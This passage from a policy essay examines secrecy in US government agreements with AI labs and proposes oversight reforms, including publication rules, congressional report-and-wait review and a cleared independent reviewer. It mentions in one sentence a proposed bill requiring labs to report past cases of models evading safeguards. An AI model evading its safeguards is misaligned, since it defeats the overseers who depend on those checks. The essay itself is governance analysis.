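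The secrecy also affects reporters. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit, Hendrix (2026) said that his news outlet, Tech Policy Press, had covered classified programs before, but never a case in which a few private companies knew the details of an unclassified set of rules. He did not claim that the scheme had favored government insiders or benefactors, but he wanted to investigate whether it had and said he could not do so without documents.

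It is even harder for the public to learn why officials held back a particular model. A lab could sue to make officials disclose their reasons, but a lab waiting for clearance has a strong reason not to. The intelligence committees could ask for the NSA's test scores if the testing counts as an intelligence activity. Merve Hickok, whose article Hendrix attached, suspected that even a model's developers might not learn its score unless they hold clearances. The public's only record of what officials do under the framework is the government's list of 28 messages clearing trusted partners. A single published document could not show whether officials treat labs evenly, so the framework needs both a published text and a reader with a security clearance who can report publicly.

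The Accord's existence and terms have been public since September 29, and only the companies' conduct is hidden. Their boards will see the audits, but FOIA requesters will not unless a company gives the government a copy. A congressional committee has a better chance because it can subpoena a company directly, and the Accord is not classified. But the audits have no due date, so a committee that sent subpoenas in January might find that none were finished. A listed company might also have to disclose an audit finding serious enough to matter to investors. The simplest remedy is a legal duty to publish the findings.

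### What no overseer could see

Some agreements escape every overseer in the table. An official who phones a lab to ask for a delay may leave no record. A committee could question both parties under oath, but only if it learned of the call. If a lab quietly agreed to shelve a model, there would be no release to prompt questions.

A breach of a contract's use limits could be just as invisible. Anthropic says it cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified networks, so the military would have to report its own breaches. Committees can demand logs, but only if the military keeps them.

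Nobody can see all the deals together either. Suppose officials cleared a lab's new model quickly because the lab had accepted looser terms in a Pentagon contract. The armed services committees could see the contract, and the Senate's homeland security committee could see the review rules, but neither would see that the two decisions were linked. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no existing body has the job of checking.

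### What reformers propose

The broadest campaign is to get the framework published. In a September 9 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners wrote that the framework "must be public". The Next Web points out that the signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Free Press and Public Citizen on the left, groups that agree on little else in technology policy.

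The government could meet most of this demand by publishing an unclassified text and putting the hacking test in a classified annex, as Congress does with its intelligence bills. Trump could order this without a new law. But officials would decide what goes into the annex and could move embarrassing passages there too, so somebody with a clearance would have to check their choices.

Several senators want to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, lists three banned uses: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Just Security reports that the Senate's version of this year's defense bill includes all three bans and drops a waiver that Slotkin's bill would have allowed for autonomous weapons.

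These bans would matter even if the contracts stayed secret. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the law sets the limit on use, so Congress can tighten every such contract at once by changing the law, without seeing any of them.

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, goes furthest on reporting. It would work like this:

1. The defense secretary designates high-consequence uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting and analysis of people inside the United States.
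2. A senior official approves each one in writing after testing, legal review and arrangements for keeping logs.
3. The department tells the armed services committees at least 15 days before it first deploys a category of use. In extraordinary circumstances it can tell them up to 48 hours afterwards.
4. Labs report stolen model weights within 72 hours and worrying model behavior within seven days. The committees hear within another seven days.

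The bill would probably stop the Navy's search in San Diego. It bans the use of AI to map the movements and associations of Americans in the United States. Its exception for counterintelligence requires a specific, credible threat, and a search of a whole city for suspicious patterns does not start with one. But the bill would not require the Pentagon to show Congress the use limits in a lab's contract, and no other pending bill appears to require this.

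Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, have also proposed that labs with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more report on their security, on who can access their model weights, and on past cases of models evading safeguards. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the companies would have to certify these reports at least every 90 days. This would help the Pentagon scrutinize labs but would not make the Pentagon itself easier to scrutinize.

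A public register of every agreement with a lab would show which deals exist, which people need to know before they can scrutinize any of them. Senator Warren's May 2025 bill comes closest to this. It would require annual public reports on competition in AI procurement, starting in January 2027, according to congress.wiki's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025). The bill has not advanced since she introduced it, and it would not cover agreements that involve no purchase, such as CAISI's.

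Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want independent audits to be mandatory. A duty to publish the results would matter just as much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, though her firm sells such assessments and could gain from formal standards.

Expiry dates would force officials to defend a deal again, though they work best when people can see what is being renewed. Gillibrand's bill would let Congress approve particular autonomous weapons for three years at a time. The Patriot Act provision behind the NSA's phone-records program lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress passed a narrower version the next day. But Congress had extended the earlier version in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public did not know what it was being used for.

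### The Case-Zablocki Act

Congress has already dealt with presidents who make commitments out of its sight. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 made the State Department send it the texts of binding agreements with other countries that were not treaties. A 2022 amendment extended this to many non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes how the law works now:

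1. Every month, the secretary of state sends congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of agreements finalized the month before.
2. A non-binding text counts if it could significantly affect foreign policy. It also counts if the chair or the senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing.
3. The secretary explains the legal authority for each agreement.
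4. At least every 120 days, the department publishes many of the texts that have taken effect. Classified agreements and certain military ones are exempt.

The minority's right to ask has already worked. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used it to request the arrangements for detaining deported people in El Salvador, and the department included the text in its May report. The Democrats who wrote to the administration about AI in 2026 did not have that right.

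Most of this would carry over to company deals. A similar law could cover memoranda and voluntary commitments, which procurement rules miss. The existing law might already cover a memorandum with the French lab Mistral, because it includes agreements with "foreign entities", but it would not cover one with OpenAI. Outsiders could also sue to enforce a publication requirement. The publisher of *Lawfare* sued the State Department over late and missing texts, and on August 31, 2026 a judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge reasoned that being denied information the law requires the government to publish is enough of an injury to sue over.

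A law on AI deals modeled on the act would need to change three of its features. The act exempts non-binding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, and copying that exemption would leave out many of the most important deals. It requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but apparently not non-binding ones, so the same rule would miss a phone call asking a lab to wait. And for every non-binding text whose legal basis it had published by July 2026, the State Department gave the same general statement about the president's power over foreign affairs. The new law would have to require a specific legal basis for each agreement.

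The original 1972 act also let the president send a sensitive agreement only to the two foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. Congress could similarly have classified AI contracts reported only to the armed services committees, without publishing them. Compliance with the 1972 law is still imperfect, and in June 2026 GAO made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report more promptly and completely.

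### Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act

The Case-Zablocki Act informs Congress after officials have agreed a text. Other laws make the government wait, an arrangement the Congressional Research Service (2023) calls "report-and-wait". Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act applies it to agreements on sharing civilian nuclear technology:

1. The government negotiates an agreement that should meet nine conditions set by law, such as a promise not to use the material for weapons.
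2. The president sends Congress the text with an unclassified assessment of the risk that nuclear weapons will spread. A classified annex holds the secret evidence.
3. The foreign affairs committees have 30 days for consultation, and Congress then has another 60 to consider the agreement. Only days when Congress is in continuous session count.
4. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. One that needs an exemption takes effect only if Congress approves it.

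The president can veto a resolution against an agreement, so Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to block the agreement. It never did so in the law's first four decades. Even so, the waiting period gives lawmakers time to object. In 2008, after Russia invaded Georgia, President George W. Bush withdrew an agreement with Russia that was before Congress.

The conditions are the best part to borrow. Congress could write a few limits on military AI into law, let any contract that met them take effect automatically, and require a vote on the rest. The Pentagon would have to defend an exception in advance, and a lab would not have to bargain alone over limits that Congress had already set.

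The waiting period would carry over to AI agreements much less well. A renewed nuclear agreement with China went to Congress in April 2015 and took effect in late October. On that timetable, OpenAI's February contract would have started around the end of August. That wait would be far too long for a model release, since OpenAI's limited preview lasted only thirteen days. But nuclear cooperation agreements are frameworks under which officials later license individual exports. Congress could similarly review the model-review framework once and let officials apply it to each model without further congressional review.

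### Britain's Independent Reviewer

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is one person, usually a senior barrister, who reads secret material and reports to the public. The job works roughly like this:

1. The home secretary appoints somebody from outside government, who receives a security clearance.
2. The reviewer reads classified papers and questions police, intelligence officers and critics of the laws.
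3. The reviewer reports at least once a year on how officials use the main terrorism laws, and can choose other subjects to examine.
4. Ministers must put the annual report before Parliament, and the government publishes a response.

In 2016 the government asked the reviewer, David Anderson, whether its intelligence agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. He recruited a small security-cleared team that included a former technical director at GCHQ, and they studied about 60 cases. Anderson's public report found a proven need for three of the four powers and a plausible but unproven need for the other. Parliament had the report before it finished voting on the law.

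That is close to what the framework needs. A reviewer with a technical team could read all the approvals of trusted partners and report, without naming the partners, whether officials had treated similar labs alike. They could also look across committee boundaries for bargains that link one deal with another.

However, the British reviewer mostly examines public laws, so readers can compare the report with the statute, which they could not do with an unpublished framework. The reviewer also has no power to compel a company to answer, so a version for AI would need a legal right to see labs' records.

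The United States already has a similar body for surveillance, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In 2014 it reported that the NSA's phone-records program lacked a proper legal basis, which helped the case for narrowing the law. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few to conduct official business. An American reviewer who depended on the president might be removed after the first critical report. Congress could instead place the reviewer in the legislative branch, as it did with GAO.

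### Objections and replies

Section 123 would slow the military or the labs, as some people worry scrutiny will, but monthly reporting would not delay any deal because it happens after signature. Secrecy has not prevented delays, since officials held up GPT-5.6 before they had finished writing their own rules.

A more serious worry is that companies would refuse to cooperate, since both CAISI and Britain depend on their goodwill for access to unreleased models. Three labs kept working with the British government after it published the full memoranda they had signed. This is only modest evidence that companies would accept disclosure, because those memoranda require little of them. A better answer to the worry is for officials to publish their own rules and a contract's use limits while keeping what companies submit confidential. If a lab will accept a use limit only when it is secret, the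 limit may not be worth much.

Leaks are another risk, because every extra reader of a secret text might reveal it. This is a reason to keep fewer secrets as well as to allow fewer readers, since nobody can leak what the government has already published. Some leaks come from outside Congress. Thomas Tamm, who helped expose the warrantless wiretapping program, worked at the Justice Department. Still, a cleared reviewer should not hold the details of an unfixed security flaw for longer than necessary.

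A reviewer may also grow too close to the people under review. Max Hill left Britain's reviewer post in 2018 to run the national prosecution service, which brings terrorism cases. Critics could reasonably ask whether a reviewer hoping for such a job would be independent, though Hill may have been. A fixed term and a ban on later jobs with labs or the agencies would help, as would letting the minority party in Congress choose a deputy. Financial auditing offers a useful precedent for company audits. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

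Finally, a clearance can keep its holder from speaking publicly. A reviewer who has read classified material usually needs official permission to write about it, and the government can revoke the clearance. In 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A judge blocked the revocation that December, after Zaid had gone without access for months.

Congress could reduce this danger by giving officials a deadline for removing secrets from a reviewer's report and letting a court settle disputes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would take a small step of this kind for whistleblowers by giving inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance to an employee who wants to contact the intelligence committees.

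No rule would remove the danger completely, which is a strong reason to publish the basic terms as well. A cleared reviewer can check how officials apply a rule, but people without clearances are freer to argue that the rule itself is wrong, which they can do only if they can read it.
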